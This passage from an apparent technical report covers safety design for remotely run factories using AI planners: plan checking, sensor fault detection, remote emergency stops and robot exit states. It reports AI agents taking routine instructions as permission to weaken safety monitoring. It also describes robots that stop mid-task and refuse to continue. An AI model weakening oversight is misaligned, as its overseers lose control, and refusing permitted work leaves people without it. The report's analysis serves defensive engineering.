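| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2 | 12.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | not tested | 23.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1 | 5.8 | 15.4 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | not tested | not tested | 76.9 | 38.5 |

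Without LEASH's checks, even the best model caused harm or danger in about one in eleven simulated runs. The checks helped every model, but the zero harm rates for the real arm are limited evidence because each comes from only 13 runs, one per task. A robot that did harm 20% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of completing 13 runs without harm. The tasks also involve phones, pans and laundry baskets rather than presses or lathes, so the rates cannot be applied to a factory.

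The stronger models became more cautious when a real person was present. Four of them never safely completed either of two tasks, moving a cleaver around a hand and giving someone a small knife. In some runs the robot lifted its arm and then refused to continue. Such caution would often be welcome during maintenance in a lights-out plant, but a robot that stops while holding a heavy part above a technician is not in a safe state.

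Simulated tests leave out much of what happens after a mistake. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and similar systems, points out that resetting a simulation after each attempt does not show that a robot can recover in the physical world. At night, a robot that drops a part has to deal with it or leave it until morning. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, notes that ASIMOV-Agentic neither certifies a complete system nor establishes what a robot may do at a particular site.

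### Limiting what a planner can do

The first defence is to let the planner call only functions on a fixed list, so that it cannot invent new actions. In the simulated block factory, a separate program also removed physically impossible calls from the list before each turn, such as inspecting a plate that was not yet in the inspection station. But checking actions one at a time against a list can still allow a dangerous sequence. Any useful list would include picking up a cup, moving it and putting it down, which together allow a robot to carry milk over a power strip.

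The second defence checks the whole plan against written rules before the first step runs. Suppose a part jams on a conveyor inside a fenced robot cell, and the planner proposes four steps to clear it. The cell's door is closed but unlocked. A rule forbids the arm or the conveyor from starting unless the door is closed and locked.

| Step in the plan | Condition that must hold | Result |
|---|---|---|
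| 1. Stop the conveyor | None, because stopping is always allowed | Accepted |
| 2. Move the arm to the jammed part | Door closed and locked | Rejected, because the door is unlocked |
| 3. Lift the part into the scrap bin | Door closed and locked | Not reached |
| 4. Restart the conveyor | Door closed and locked, belt clear | Not reached |

The checker returns the plan with the reason for the rejection. The planner might then satisfy the rule by adding a first step that locks the door. But the door may be unlocked because a technician has gone in to clear the same jam, and locking it would shut the technician in with the robot. The engineers should therefore keep door locking off the planner's list. The conveyor can stop, but the rest of the plan waits until someone at the cell has confirmed that it is empty, locked the door and pressed the reset button.

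Engineers can check generated controller code against similar rules, such as never opening a clamp while the spindle turns. Simulation covers only the situations the testers try, and a program with 40 on/off inputs has more than a trillion possible input combinations, before counting the order in which the inputs change. Model checking, a mathematical method that examines every state a program can reach, can sometimes prove that the code never breaks a rule. The proof covers only the rules engineers wrote down, and it assumes that their description of the machine is correct. The solve rates for the block factory are weaker evidence of safety, because they measure completed orders and none of the tests included a danger to people.

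LEASH uses a trained model as the checker, so it can catch hazards that no rule covers. The model scores the safety of the user's instruction and each proposed action, then scores gripper opening and pouring again just before they happen. A low score blocks the step. For the two strongest OpenAI models, the checks added only 1.7% to the average task time. But the first check stopped only about half of the unsafe requests in simulation, and the planners, which had the same written safety policy, refused the rest. Weaker planners followed the policy less reliably, which partly explains the harm that remained. The checker also uses the same camera images as the planner, so a dirty lens could mislead both. A safety filter can also limit the arm's speed and position, but it doesn't take into account what is in the cup, such as milk.

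Human approval is the third defence, and it works best for a small number of unusual plans. If a remote operator has to approve 300 plans in an eight-hour night, each gets about a minute and a half, and the operator soon approves them out of habit. The plant could instead require approval only when a plan restarts a stopped machine or uses a combination of actions the plant has never run. The operator then needs more than the planner's summary, such as live camera images and the state of the door switch, because a planner that has misread the scene will describe it wrongly.

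The last defence is to give the planner no way to change the safety logic, which includes the safety controller's program, its bypass switches and the rules in the plan checker. In October 2026, according to ABC News, OpenAI described two cases in which its AI agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. A model could also misinterpret a prompt that forbids such changes. A connection that lets the planner read the door's status but not write to the safety controller blocks those writes however the model interprets its instructions.

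In the jammed cell, the safety controller also covers the time after the checker has accepted a plan. If the technician opens the door one second later, the controller detects this through its own switch and cuts power to the arm's motors. This is a safe stop for a fixed arm with brakes, but not for a robot that has to balance. The robot policy might also detect the technician. Google's models can detect people entering their work area and should then stop, but Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes this feature as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A designer therefore cannot count it towards the performance level required of the door's safety function.

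## Detecting faults without people on site

Workers on the floor notice faults that no safety function covers. To replace these workers, a plant needs more sensors, and software that can tell a fault from ordinary variation in thousands of readings.

### Replacing the worker's senses

| What a worker notices | What can replace it | What the replacement may miss |
|---|---|---|
| A grinding bearing | Vibration sensor on the machine | Faults in the machine next to it |
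| A straining motor | Measurement of the motor's current | A jam that takes little extra force |
| A hot casing | Temperature sensor or thermal camera | Hot spots away from the sensor or out of view |
| Hissing air or a changed cutting sound | Microphone | Quiet leaks in a noisy hall |
| The smell of gas or hot insulation | Gas and smoke detectors | Gases the detector was not built for, and smoke that ventilation carries away |
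| A puddle, a fallen part or a flame | Fixed camera with image software | Anything in a blind spot or behind a dirty lens |
| Something odd on a walk round the hall | Inspection robot | Anything that starts just after the robot has passed |

Installing such a device does not guarantee detection, as the undetected fire at Andover showed. Image software is especially hard to judge from published tests. Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues point out in *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) that the popular test sets for visual inspection contain artificial defects photographed in laboratories, and that new methods often do much worse in production. 武 and 洪 report that the flame-recognition software at the Shenyang workshop has made safety management over 30% more efficient, but that figure doesn't measure how many fires the software would miss.

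An inspection robot carries one set of cameras, microphones and gas sensors past many machines. Besides the robots at Ansteel's ore plant, 武 and 洪 mention four-legged robots from a Hangzhou company that already work in power supply, firefighting, security patrols and industrial maintenance. If a robot completes a round every two hours, it reaches a fault that starts at a random moment after one hour on average and two hours at worst. This is soon enough for a slow oil leak but not for a burning cable.

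Robots may be more useful for checking alarms. A remote operator can send one to look at a machine whose sensor gives an unusual reading, and the robot's camera does not depend on that sensor's wiring. However, a robot could ignite leaking gas unless it is designed for explosive atmospheres.

### Self-tests and redundant sensors

The first layer of fault detection checks the sensors. Many industrial sensors send their reading as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps, so software can tell a broken wire, which gives zero current, from a low reading. Software can also reject physically impossible values, jumps too fast to be real, and readings that stay flat while the process around them changes, as happened with the stuck gauge at Buncefield.

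A sensor that drifts slowly to a believable value passes all these tests. A second sensor can reveal the drift, but only once it is fairly large. If two thermometers are each accurate to within 1 °C, healthy ones can disagree by 2 °C, so a plant might set the alarm at a difference of 3 °C. If the healthy thermometer reads 1 °C low, the faulty one can drift to 4 °C low before the alarm sounds.

When two sensors disagree, their readings alone don't show which one is wrong. With three, the controller can use the middle value, so one bad sensor does little harm. But three identical thermometers in the same dirty fitting may all drift together.

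### Statistical process monitoring

Different kinds of sensors can also check each other. A pump's motor current and its flow normally rise and fall together, so a change in one without the other suggests a fault. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds such relationships in records of normal operation. It summarises many measurements as a smaller number of weighted sums, called components, that account for most of the normal variation.

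The software first converts each reading to z, its distance from the normal average in standard deviations. From these it calculates the component scores t₁ to t_k and then two statistics:

T² = t₁²/λ₁ + … + t_k²/λ_k

SPE = (z₁ − ẑ₁)² + … + (z_n − ẑ_n)²

Here λ is the variance of each score in normal operation, and ẑ is the value of each sensor reconstructed from the components. Hotelling's T² is large when the readings follow their usual patterns but vary more than normal, as in an overload. The squared prediction error (SPE, also called Q) is large when the readings break those patterns, as when a pipe leaks or a sensor drifts.

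Suppose a pump normally draws 20 A and delivers 50 m³ an hour, with standard deviations of 2 A and 5 m³ an hour and a correlation of 0.9. With one principal component, T² is (z₁ + z₂)²/3.8 and SPE is (z₁ − z₂)²/2, where z₁ and z₂ are the deviations of current and flow from their normal values, in standard deviations. In normal running, each statistic exceeds its limit (6.6 for T², 0.66 for SPE) 1% of the time.

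| Situation | Current, A | Flow, m³/h | T² | SPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy but normal | 23 | 56.5 | 2.1 | 0.02 |
| Overload | 25.6 | 64 | **8.3** | 0 |
| Worn pump | 23 | 47.5 | 0.3 | **2.0** |

Every reading in the table is within three standard deviations of its average, so separate limits on each reading at that distance would raise no alarm. T² detects the overload, and SPE detects the worn pump, which draws more current than usual but delivers less. A leak before the flow meter or a faulty meter could produce the same SPE, so someone still has to find the cause.

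*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) uses both statistics to monitor a simulated acetone plant. Its model has 42 inputs and 23 components. The software reports a fault when either statistic exceeds its limit in three consecutive readings, taken 30 seconds apart. The standard formula gave a T² limit of 42.1, but Vyas and Mercangöz raised it to 67.9 because the model's normal data included harmless disturbances, such as changes in feed temperature. The higher limit prevents false alarms but makes the detector less sensitive.

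Monitoring too much equipment with one model can hide a local fault. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) monitored ten copies of a simulated plant together and introduced each fault into only one of them. PCA detected none of the faults, but methods that allow for curved relationships between measurements did better.

### Learned detectors

Neural networks can also represent curved relationships. An autoencoder is a network trained to compress normal readings and then reconstruct them. It usually reconstructs unfamiliar patterns poorly, so the size of the error serves as the alarm score, much like SPE. Another type of network, the LSTM, learns how readings normally change over time.

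Researchers often compare detectors on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulation of a chemical plant published in 1993 with a set of standard faults. Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, tested five methods on 17 of these faults. The table gives the percentage of readings each method classified correctly for five of the faults.

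| Fault | Fixed limits | PCA | Autoencoder | Linear regressions | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4: reactor cooling water | 87.1 | 85.4 | 85.9 | 99.7 | 98.5 |
| 5: condenser cooling water | 41.0 | 16.4 | 65.7 | 99.7 | 28.6 |
| 10: feed temperature | 49.3 | 19.1 | 19.5 | 66.1 | 20.7 |
| 13: reaction rate | 82.5 | 79.1 | 80.0 | 93.3 | 95.0 |
| 19: undisclosed | 42.3 | 8.9 | 10.4 | 69.4 | 22.8 |

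The best method overall was one of the simplest, a set of linear formulas that each predict one sensor's reading from all the others. It still misclassified about a third of the readings for five of the 17 faults.

Fixed limits at three standard deviations scored higher than PCA on every fault, but false alarms may explain part of the difference. A healthy reading falls outside these limits 0.27% of the time. If the simulation's 53 variables were independent, at least one would fall outside its limits in about 13% of normal samples. The comparison does not include a false-alarm rate for each method.

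It gives no delays either, but they can be roughly estimated from the scores. Each test ran for 48 hours with a reading every three minutes, so a score of 99.7% means three misclassified readings out of 960. If all three came just after the fault began, the delay was about nine minutes. For fault 19, the same method misclassified 294 readings, which cover nearly 15 hours.

The comparison leaves out faults 3, 9 and 15. Researchers widely regard these as undetectable, according to a companion paper by Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026), *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning*. Fault 15 is a sticking valve, an ordinary problem in a factory. In *Second-Order Component Analysis for Fault Detection* (2021), PCA missed 94.25% of the readings taken during this fault and raised false alarms on 1.88% of normal ones. An autoencoder missed slightly more.

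Fault detectors that do well in simulation often do not do as well on real equipment. After tests on the Tennessee Eastman simulation, Hartung, Franks and colleagues (2023) recommended detectors based on reconstruction error. In *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026) tested 30 detectors on data from two pilot distillation plants. Average scores were far below those usually reported for the simulation, and no method was best throughout. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, found a similar drop for simulated attacks when he held the false-alarm rate fixed. Companies seldom release real process data, though *NoBOOM*, a 2025 collection, includes some from a running process at the chemical company BASF.

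*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Process-Complex Industrial Time Series* (Krasnikov, Meitz and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on production machines. The researchers trained autoencoders on normal runs from 118 machines in the field and tested them on 46 other runs, 22 of them faulty. The best type of autoencoder had an average F1 score of 0.99. This score combines the share of faults found with the share of alarms that are correct, and its maximum is 1. Isolation forest, an older method, averaged 0.12 and never found more than four of the 22 faults.

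The 0.99 is a best case, because the researchers chose each alarm threshold using the test runs. With only 24 normal runs, even zero false alarms would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 12%. The detectors judged complete runs, so the test does not show how early an alarm would come.

### Checking the controller's own inputs

A learned controller can make bad decisions even when every machine and sensor is working properly, if conditions have moved outside its training data. A plant can check for this distribution shift by applying T² and SPE to the controller's own inputs, with the training data as the reference. A high SPE means the controller is receiving a combination of inputs that was rare or absent in training. For a robot policy that uses camera images, software can make the same comparison on a numerical summary of each image.

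Averages over time reveal smaller shifts than single readings do. For example, a shift of half a standard deviation in one input is unremarkable in any single reading. But the average of 60 independent readings normally varies by only 0.13 standard deviations, so the same shift is almost four times the average's usual variation. Successive readings in a real process are correlated, so averaging helps less than this.

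The monitor's reference data must be the data the controller was trained on. If engineers trained the controller on a simulator but built the monitor from plant records, the monitor could accept conditions that the simulator never produced.

Even a correct input check can miss a change in how the plant responds. An oven with a partly blocked burner may show familiar temperatures and valve positions but warm up more slowly than before. To detect this, the software has to predict the next temperature from the current one and the valve position, then compare the prediction with the measured temperature.

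An unfamiliar input does not prove that the controller is failing. The controller at Yokkaichi kept working through large changes in outdoor temperature, and a monitor with reference data only from summer would have raised alarms all winter. If each alarm switches the plant to its reserve controller, the owner loses much of the benefit of learned control. The opposite error is to build one broad model of normal operation from every product and season. Ammar Khodja and colleagues explain that moderate faults then fall inside the widened limits, and the detector finds a drifting sensor only after the error is large. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) calls this a "blind spot" and proposes detectors that account for the current product.

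### False alarms and the remote operator

Suppose a plant checks 2,000 signals every minute, and each check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm. The number of false alarms per day is

2,000 × 1,440 × 1/10,000 = 288

or one every five minutes. If the plant has one real fault that day, only one alarm in 289 is genuine.

This leaves no capacity for real alarms. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, the three main publications on alarm management say an operator can manage at most 12 new alarms an hour, or 288 a day, over the long term. Emerson, a control-system vendor, gives the same maximum in a table of typical targets and calls for action above 432 a day. These limits come largely from companies' practical experience, and they may be too high for a remote operator who has no colleague on site to check alarms.

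Requiring three bad readings in a row, as Vyas and Mercangöz do, removes many false alarms. It would remove practically all of them if the readings were independent, but noise often persists from one check to the next. If each false reading has a 50% chance of recurring at the next check, a quarter of the 288 false readings a day will still become alarms, or 72 a day. The rule also delays the alarm for each real fault by two minutes.

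Combining signals helps more. If the 2,000 signals belong to 50 machines and the software calculates one T² and one SPE for each machine, it makes 100 checks a minute instead of 2,000. At the same error rate, that gives about 14 false alarms a day. The operator then learns which machine is behaving oddly, but not why. To help find the cause, Vyas and Mercangöz rank the sensors by how much each contributes to the statistics. Learned detectors do not always offer a reliable equivalent. Ammar Khodja and colleagues compared the sensor relationships their network had learned with 22 known physical connections in the simulated plant, and the network did not recover all the necessary ones.

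Real faults also produce too many alarms. When a pump stops, the operator may get separate alarms for low flow, a falling level and a rising temperature. Alarm grouping shows these as a single event under the first alarm. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, gives an example in which an alarm flood starts at more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Grouping can prevent many floods, but if a second pump fails at the same time, it may hide that pump's alarms in the first pump's group.

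Under the same IChemE definitions, an alarm should also require the operator to act, so a bearing that may fail in three weeks should go on the morning maintenance list rather than trigger an alarm.

One remote operator can supervise several plants only if each produces few alarms. If checking an alarm by camera takes ten minutes, the operator can handle at most six an hour, which across four plants is 1.5 an hour each, or 36 a day. Even if alarms average no more than this, the operator falls behind when a storm or a dip in the electricity supply sets them off at all four plants at once.

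### Faults that stay hidden

A good controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. In the simulated acetone plant, Vyas and Mercangöz warmed the condenser's cooling water by 3 °C. The pressure in the column changed by at most 0.011 bar, because the controller opened the cooling valve from about 60% to 69%. A detector monitoring only the pressure would have registered almost no change.

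In their equations, cooling depends on the valve opening multiplied by the condenser's effectiveness. If the condenser gradually gets dirty, a valve that starts 60% open can therefore compensate until effectiveness has dropped by 40%. The pressure looks normal until the valve is fully open, then starts to rise. Acting late may not be enough. In four test scenarios where the condenser suddenly lost most of its cooling, none of the single corrective actions that Vyas and Mercangöz evaluated led to recovery.

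The remedy is to monitor the controller's outputs as well as the measurements it controls, which is why their PCA model includes those outputs. Compensation probably also explains the low scores on Tennessee Eastman fault 5, where the control loops eventually bring most measurements back to normal while the cooling valve stays in a new position. A learned controller could make such faults harder to find because it may spread the correction over several valves and move each one only slightly.

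Drone experiments suggest another warning sign. In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) made 247 flights with one type of drone, using either healthy propellers or ones with 10% or 15% of a blade missing. The drone flew almost normally with 10% damage, occasionally lost control in demanding conditions at 15%, and did so consistently near 30%.

The researchers measured how closely each rotor-speed reading resembled the one before it, because a system close to instability recovers more slowly from small disturbances. A similarity value from a flight with 10% damage exceeded one from a healthy flight 59% of the time, and 76% of the time at 15% damage (50% would mean no difference). A single value is too weak a signal to trigger an alarm, but many values could reveal a trend. The method needs a healthy machine for comparison and does not show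 how close the damaged one is to instability. Nobody seems to have tested it on a factory controller.

A second problem arises when the detector and the controller learn from the same data. If a thermometer reads 5 °C low throughout the recording period, the controller learns to run the oven 5 °C too hot and the detector learns that this is normal. This is a common-cause failure, even if the two models run on separate computers. Krasnikov and colleagues reduced the risk of learning from worn machines by using only data from the first two months after each machine was commissioned, although a fault present from the first day would still look normal. Some checks need no training data, such as comparing the amount of material entering a tank with the amount leaving it. Engineers can also introduce harmless test faults and see whether the detector responds.

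The third case is a sensor that fails at a plausible value. One of the faults in the acetone plant makes the reactor's pressure sensor read 1.2 bar low. The controller is supposed to hold the pressure at 3.0 bar, so it closes the hydrogen vent until the sensor shows 3.0 again. By then the true pressure would be 4.2 bar, but the screen would look normal. The simulation has a separate protection that acts when the true pressure reaches 4.0 bar, so the faulty reading doesn't affect it. A real plant would need a second pressure sensor for this protection.

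If the error appears suddenly, the detector can find the fault from the jump in the reading. If it grows slowly, the detector can still find the fault from the position of the vent, which is unusual because the higher pressure pushes the same amount of gas through a smaller opening.

### The EU warning rule

The European Union's machinery regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires an unsupervised machine to give "an appropriate acoustic or light signal" as a warning when a fault could endanger people. The 2006 directive it replaces contains almost the same sentence, so the rule was not written for remotely run factories.

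In an empty hall, a warning signal reaches nobody at first. It can still protect a technician who is already inside or about to enter, and firefighters who arrive later, if it continues until someone has dealt with the fault. A light at each entrance would help more than one on the machine because people could see it before going in. A siren inside the building does little for neighbours in the path of a gas leak.

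The rule does not expressly require the machine to alert a remote operator. The regulation's main list of definitions does not define "unsupervised", so an owner might argue that a machine watched from a distant control room is supervised and needs no siren. Under that reading, a visiting technician would have to rely on a phone call for warning. The operator must also be able to check at all times that the warning devices work. A remote operator would probably need a microphone or sensor to confirm that the siren has sounded. A separate provision says that the information needed to control a machine must not overload the operator, and 288 false alarms a day could easily do so.

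Only autonomous mobile machinery, such as a self-driving transport robot, is explicitly required to alert someone elsewhere. If such a machine has a remote supervisor, it must warn them of present or impending situations that are unforeseen or dangerous and require intervention. No equivalent requirement applies to a fixed oven in the same hall, even though it may be the greater fire risk. The plant's designer can close this gap by also sending every siren signal to the control room, over a connection that triggers an alarm if it fails.

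## Stopping and overriding the plant from a distance

Once a warning reaches the control room, the operator needs a way to act on it. On a staffed floor, this is often a red stop button within reach. In a lights-out factory, the command may have to pass through several computers and a radio link, and the operator may not know what the machine is holding.

### Kinds of stop

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Eide and Holt (2026) stress in *ARC-2* that a risk assessment should determine which one to use and that none is the default.

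| Category | What happens | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off immediately, and the machine coasts or brakes mechanically | A light conveyor that stops almost at once |
| 1 | The motors slow the machine under control, then power goes off | A fast robot arm or a heavy spindle |
| 2 | The motors stop the machine under control, and power stays on | A robot arm waiting for its next part |

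Braking a machine with its motor before cutting the power sometimes stops it faster than cutting the power immediately. A heavy spindle that takes 20 seconds to coast to a stop might stop in three with motor braking.

Drives, the electronic units that power motors, often have these stops built in. According to SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1*, the function called safe torque off corresponds to category 0 and safe stop 1 to category 1. Safe torque off removes the force that holds up a load, so a hoist or a vertical robot axis needs a brake that works without power.

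A person triggers an emergency stop, while a sensor or gate switch triggers a protective stop. *Protective stop and emergency stop*, part of a manual for ABB robot controllers, describes separate inputs for the two, and either kind of stop can be category 0 or 1.

ISO's emergency-stop standard, ISO 13850, requires that a single human action be enough to trigger the stop. The stop overrides the machine's other functions but must not impair protective ones, such as fire suppression. It stays active until someone resets it by hand, and the reset must not start the machine. Designers must also make the stop safe in advance, so that the person pressing the button doesn't have to consider the consequences first.

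Both ISO and the European Union treat the emergency stop as a backup to guards and sensors. A button in the control room helps only if the operator knows something is wrong. When designers decide which machines a button should stop, ISO tells them to consider whether people can recognise the danger by sight, noise or smell. A remote operator has only cameras and sensors for this. A single button for the whole hall could also create new hazards by stopping every linked machine at once.

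### From the control room to the motor

An operator watching a camera feed might see a transport vehicle driving towards a technician's ladder. A stop icon on an ordinary screen may not work, because the software behind it can freeze. In Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops*, a sales executive at the component maker EAO says that an emergency stop has to be a physical switch. EAO has a commercial interest in that answer, but ISO 13850 also refers to a standard for mechanically latching devices. The control room can have such a switch, wired to a safety-rated input module.

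The module passes the signal to the safety controller, which sends a stop message to the vehicle. Many plants use the PROFIsafe protocol for this. It can run over an ordinary network, including a wireless one, because the sender and receiver check every message themselves instead of relying on the equipment in between. WAGO's *Troubleshooting PROFIsafe Modules G4* (2024) lists the errors these checks guard against, including lost, repeated, out-of-order, corrupted and late messages.

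PROFIBUS's *PROFIsafe the solution* describes the checks. Each message has a sequence number, so the receiver can detect a gap or a repeat. The designers chose a 24-bit counter because network switches can store old messages and release them later. On a simple cable, a single alternating bit would have been enough. At one message every 50 milliseconds, the counter would take almost ten days to repeat a number. A checksum, a number calculated from the message's contents, reveals corruption. A codename shared by sender and receiver prevents one vehicle from obeying a message meant for another.

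The last check is a watchdog, a timer that restarts whenever a valid message arrives. The safety controller keeps sending messages that permit the vehicle to move. If no valid message arrives within the watchdog time, the vehicle stops by itself, so a cut cable or a failed transmitter has the same effect as a stop command. The vehicle's drives stop it according to the chosen stop category.

These checks detect accidental errors but not a competent attacker, who can calculate a correct checksum. IEC (2025) has drafted a new edition of its standard for wireless operator controls, with cybersecurity provisions that cover jamming and the replay of recorded signals. The draft applies to the link between an operator's control station and a machine, not to links between machines. If a vehicle has a working watchdog, jamming cannot keep it moving but can force it to stop, which is itself dangerous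 for some equipment.

### How far a vehicle travels before it stops

The total delay matters more than any single part of it. The table gives an invented but plausible delay budget for a vehicle moving at 2 m/s.

| Stage | Longest delay, s | Distance travelled, m |
|---|---|---|
| Input module and control-room equipment | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Link from the control room to the plant | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Safety controller | 0.05 | 0.10 |
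| Wireless link, up to the watchdog limit | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Vehicle's own controller | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Brakes beginning to act | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The vehicle travels 1 m before it begins to brake. If it then slows by 2 m/s every second, it needs another metre to stop, for a total of 2 m.

The budget starts when the operator presses the button. If the video arrives 0.3 seconds late and the operator takes 1.5 seconds to react, the vehicle travels another 3.6 m before the button is pressed, for a total of 5.6 m. A laser scanner on the vehicle that triggers the brakes within 0.1 seconds would stop it in 1.2 m. A faster network could remove only a small part of that difference.

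SEW-EURODRIVE's *Entering safety parameters* recommends a watchdog time of at least three times the safety program's cycle time, and gives 150 milliseconds or more as typical. A shorter watchdog time reduces how far a machine travels after the link fails but causes more unnecessary stops.

Suppose a plant has 40 vehicles, each receives a message every 50 milliseconds, and the radio loses 1% of messages at random. If a vehicle stops after three losses in a row, the plant will have about 68 unnecessary stops a day. Raising the limit to four reduces this to fewer than one a day, and each vehicle travels only 10 cm further after a real failure. Interference usually destroys several messages together, so the real improvement would be smaller. Measuring the losses before choosing the limit is still worthwhile, because staff who have to clear dozens of needless stops will look for a way to disable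 the watchdog.

### Processes that are dangerous to stop

A motionless vehicle is usually safe, but some other equipment becomes more dangerous if everything stops at once, so its designers have to decide what should stop and what has to continue.

| Equipment | What should stop | What has to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous furnace | Burners and the supply of new parts | Cooling, ventilation and often the conveyor that empties the furnace |
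| Reactive batch | The feed of fresh chemicals | Stirring and cooling |
| Suspended load | Movement | The grip and the brake |
| Balancing robot | Walking and arm movements | Balance control |

Suppose a chemical batch at 80 °C produces enough heat to warm itself by 3 °C a minute, and cooling water removes that heat. If a remote stop also switches off the cooling pump, the batch reaches 110 °C within ten minutes, and probably sooner, because most reactions speed up as they warm. An operator who pressed the button because of a leaking pipe would have caused a much bigger problem than the leak.

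ISO 13850 allows an emergency stop to follow a set shutdown sequence, and equipment such as a magnetic chuck, which holds a workpiece by magnetism, may have to stay on. Under the EU regulation, a machine must not drop or eject a part it is holding, even if the power or network fails. The regulation also exempts a machine from having an emergency stop device if the device would not reduce the risk. An owner who relies on this exemption for a reactor still needs another remote command, such as one that shuts off the feed and turns the cooling to full.

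These protections need their own power. If a fire cuts the plant's electricity, cooling water has to come from a backup pump or a raised tank, because no one is on site to open a valve by hand.

### The walking robot that cannot simply switch off

Ding and colleagues at Siemens examined the balancing robot in the most detail. Their Unitree G1 humanoid robot walked between two workstations beside a conveyor, picking up and putting down a one-inch cube. The conveyor enclosed most of the cell, and a light curtain guarded the open side. Interrupting the curtain or pressing the emergency button made a safety controller send a stop message over wireless PROFIsafe. The cell had no contactors to cut the robot's power.

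| Stage | Time, milliseconds | Can established methods certify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 | Yes |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 | Yes |
| Safety controller processes it | 15–40 | Yes |
| Wireless message reaches the robot | 30–39, with a limit of 192 | Yes |
| Robot's computer receives and handles it | 5–20 | No |
| Robot comes to a stable stand | 300–1,000 | No |

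With normal wireless delays, the equipment outside the robot accounts for at most 100 milliseconds of a worst-case stopping time of about 1.1 seconds. The robot itself accounts for the remaining nine-tenths or so, and nobody can yet certify that part. Machinery standards assume that a machine without power is safe, but a walking robot without power falls over. The paper calls this the "fail-passive gap".

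The researchers could evaluate the stop command because the devices that produce it all have known failure rates and self-tests. But the halt itself depends on the robot maker's balancing software, which has no such figures and runs on a computer that is not safety-rated. Installing a standard industrial controller program on that computer simplified the connection but did not solve this problem.

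Stopping a humanoid robot more abruptly can make it less safe. If the stop message arrives while the robot is standing on one leg, it has to finish the step before it can stand still, because a sudden halt could make it fall. Its software must also keep working after the stop, and standing would eventually drain its battery. The robot would therefore need to sit down or lock itself into a support before the plant could leave it unattended.

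Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the halt to a category 1 stop, but it fits category 2 better because the power stays on to maintain balance. ISO 13850 allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop.

The published tests cover only the loss of communication. The researchers switched off the wireless access point, disconnected its antenna, unplugged its network cable and stopped the safety controller, three times each. In all 12 trials the robot came to a stable stand within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. The paper says this matches its time budget, but the slowest trial slightly exceeded the 1.2 seconds allowed for the watchdog and the halt together. Twelve successes are also compatible with a true fall rate of up to about 22%. The researchers postponed measuring stopping distances and needless stops, along with most of their planned tests with people entering the cell.

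### Approved exit states

A robot can lose permission to act even when there is no fault or danger. For example, an engineer may recall a model version, or an approval for one night's work may expire. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026), an article in the trade magazine Automation World, separates this case from faults and hazards because a safe action can still be unauthorised. Stopping an action halfway can also cause harm, so engineers should approve an exit state for each action, meaning the condition the robot must reach when it loses permission.

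The right way to stop a robot that is loading a heavy casting into a lathe depends on how far it has got. Before the gripper closes, the arm can withdraw. While the arm is lifting, it should lower the casting back onto the stack. Once the lathe's jaws have begun to close, it is probably safest for the lathe to finish clamping but not start the cut, and for the arm to release the casting and back away.

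Existing designs may already define some ways to stop. The OPC Foundation describes PackML, a standard model of machine states for automated equipment such as packaging machines. Many valves also have a fail position. When the power fails, for example, a spring closes a fuel valve or opens a cooling valve. Gill-Lakhowal recommends checking what these designs cover. They may specify how a packing machine stops but not what a robot policy should do with a part in the robot's gripper.

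He also recommends withdrawing permission at random moments and checking whether what happens matches the approved plan. Random tests can miss short critical phases. If the jaws are half closed for only 0.2 seconds in a one-minute cycle, there is a 37% chance that 300 random tests will all miss that phase. The plant should add deliberate tests at each change of phase. It should also record how quickly the withdrawal reached the motor and who had approved the exit.

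Eide and Holt propose a more gradual withdrawal. The robot first switches to a restricted mode, slows down and brings its current action to a safe intermediate point. It then asks a qualified operator to take over, and makes a controlled stop if nobody does within a set time. Only a breach of a hard limit, such as a collision, may justify cutting the power immediately. They have not tested the sequence or worked out how long each step may take. At an unattended plant, the request for an operator may often go unanswered, so engineers should design the controlled stop as a normal outcome.

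Eide and Holt leave open whether withdrawing authority needs a safety integrity or performance level. That presumably depends on what could happen if the withdrawal failed. If the robot would only make unapproved parts, ordinary software may be enough. But if the withdrawal is meant to keep the arm away from a technician, it is a safety function and needs a rating.

A planner may still be calculating when its permission ends, and then send an outdated command. *NavGPT-3* (2026), a software design for navigating robots, deals with this by numbering each permission. Once permission 8 replaces permission 7, the robot ignores any command numbered 7. After a protective stop, a person or system must clear the stop, refresh the robot's information about its surroundings and issue a new permission before the robot can move.

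### Who may stop and who may restart

Any person or device should be able to stop a machine safely, so the order of authority among them matters mainly for starting it. The EU regulation gives stop controls priority over start controls. If a machine has several control positions, using one must block the others, except for their stop and emergency-stop controls. A sensible order of authority for a lights-out factory applies these rules to the learned model too.

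| Rank | May stop | May restart |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety controller | Everything it protects | Nothing; it only permits a restart when its conditions hold |
| 2. Responder on site | Any machine, by button or padlock | Machines the responder has checked and left |
| 3. Remote operator | Any machine, through its approved exit | Machines with no one inside and no local control in force |
| 4. Learned model | Its own task | Its own task after a routine pause, such as a wait for parts |

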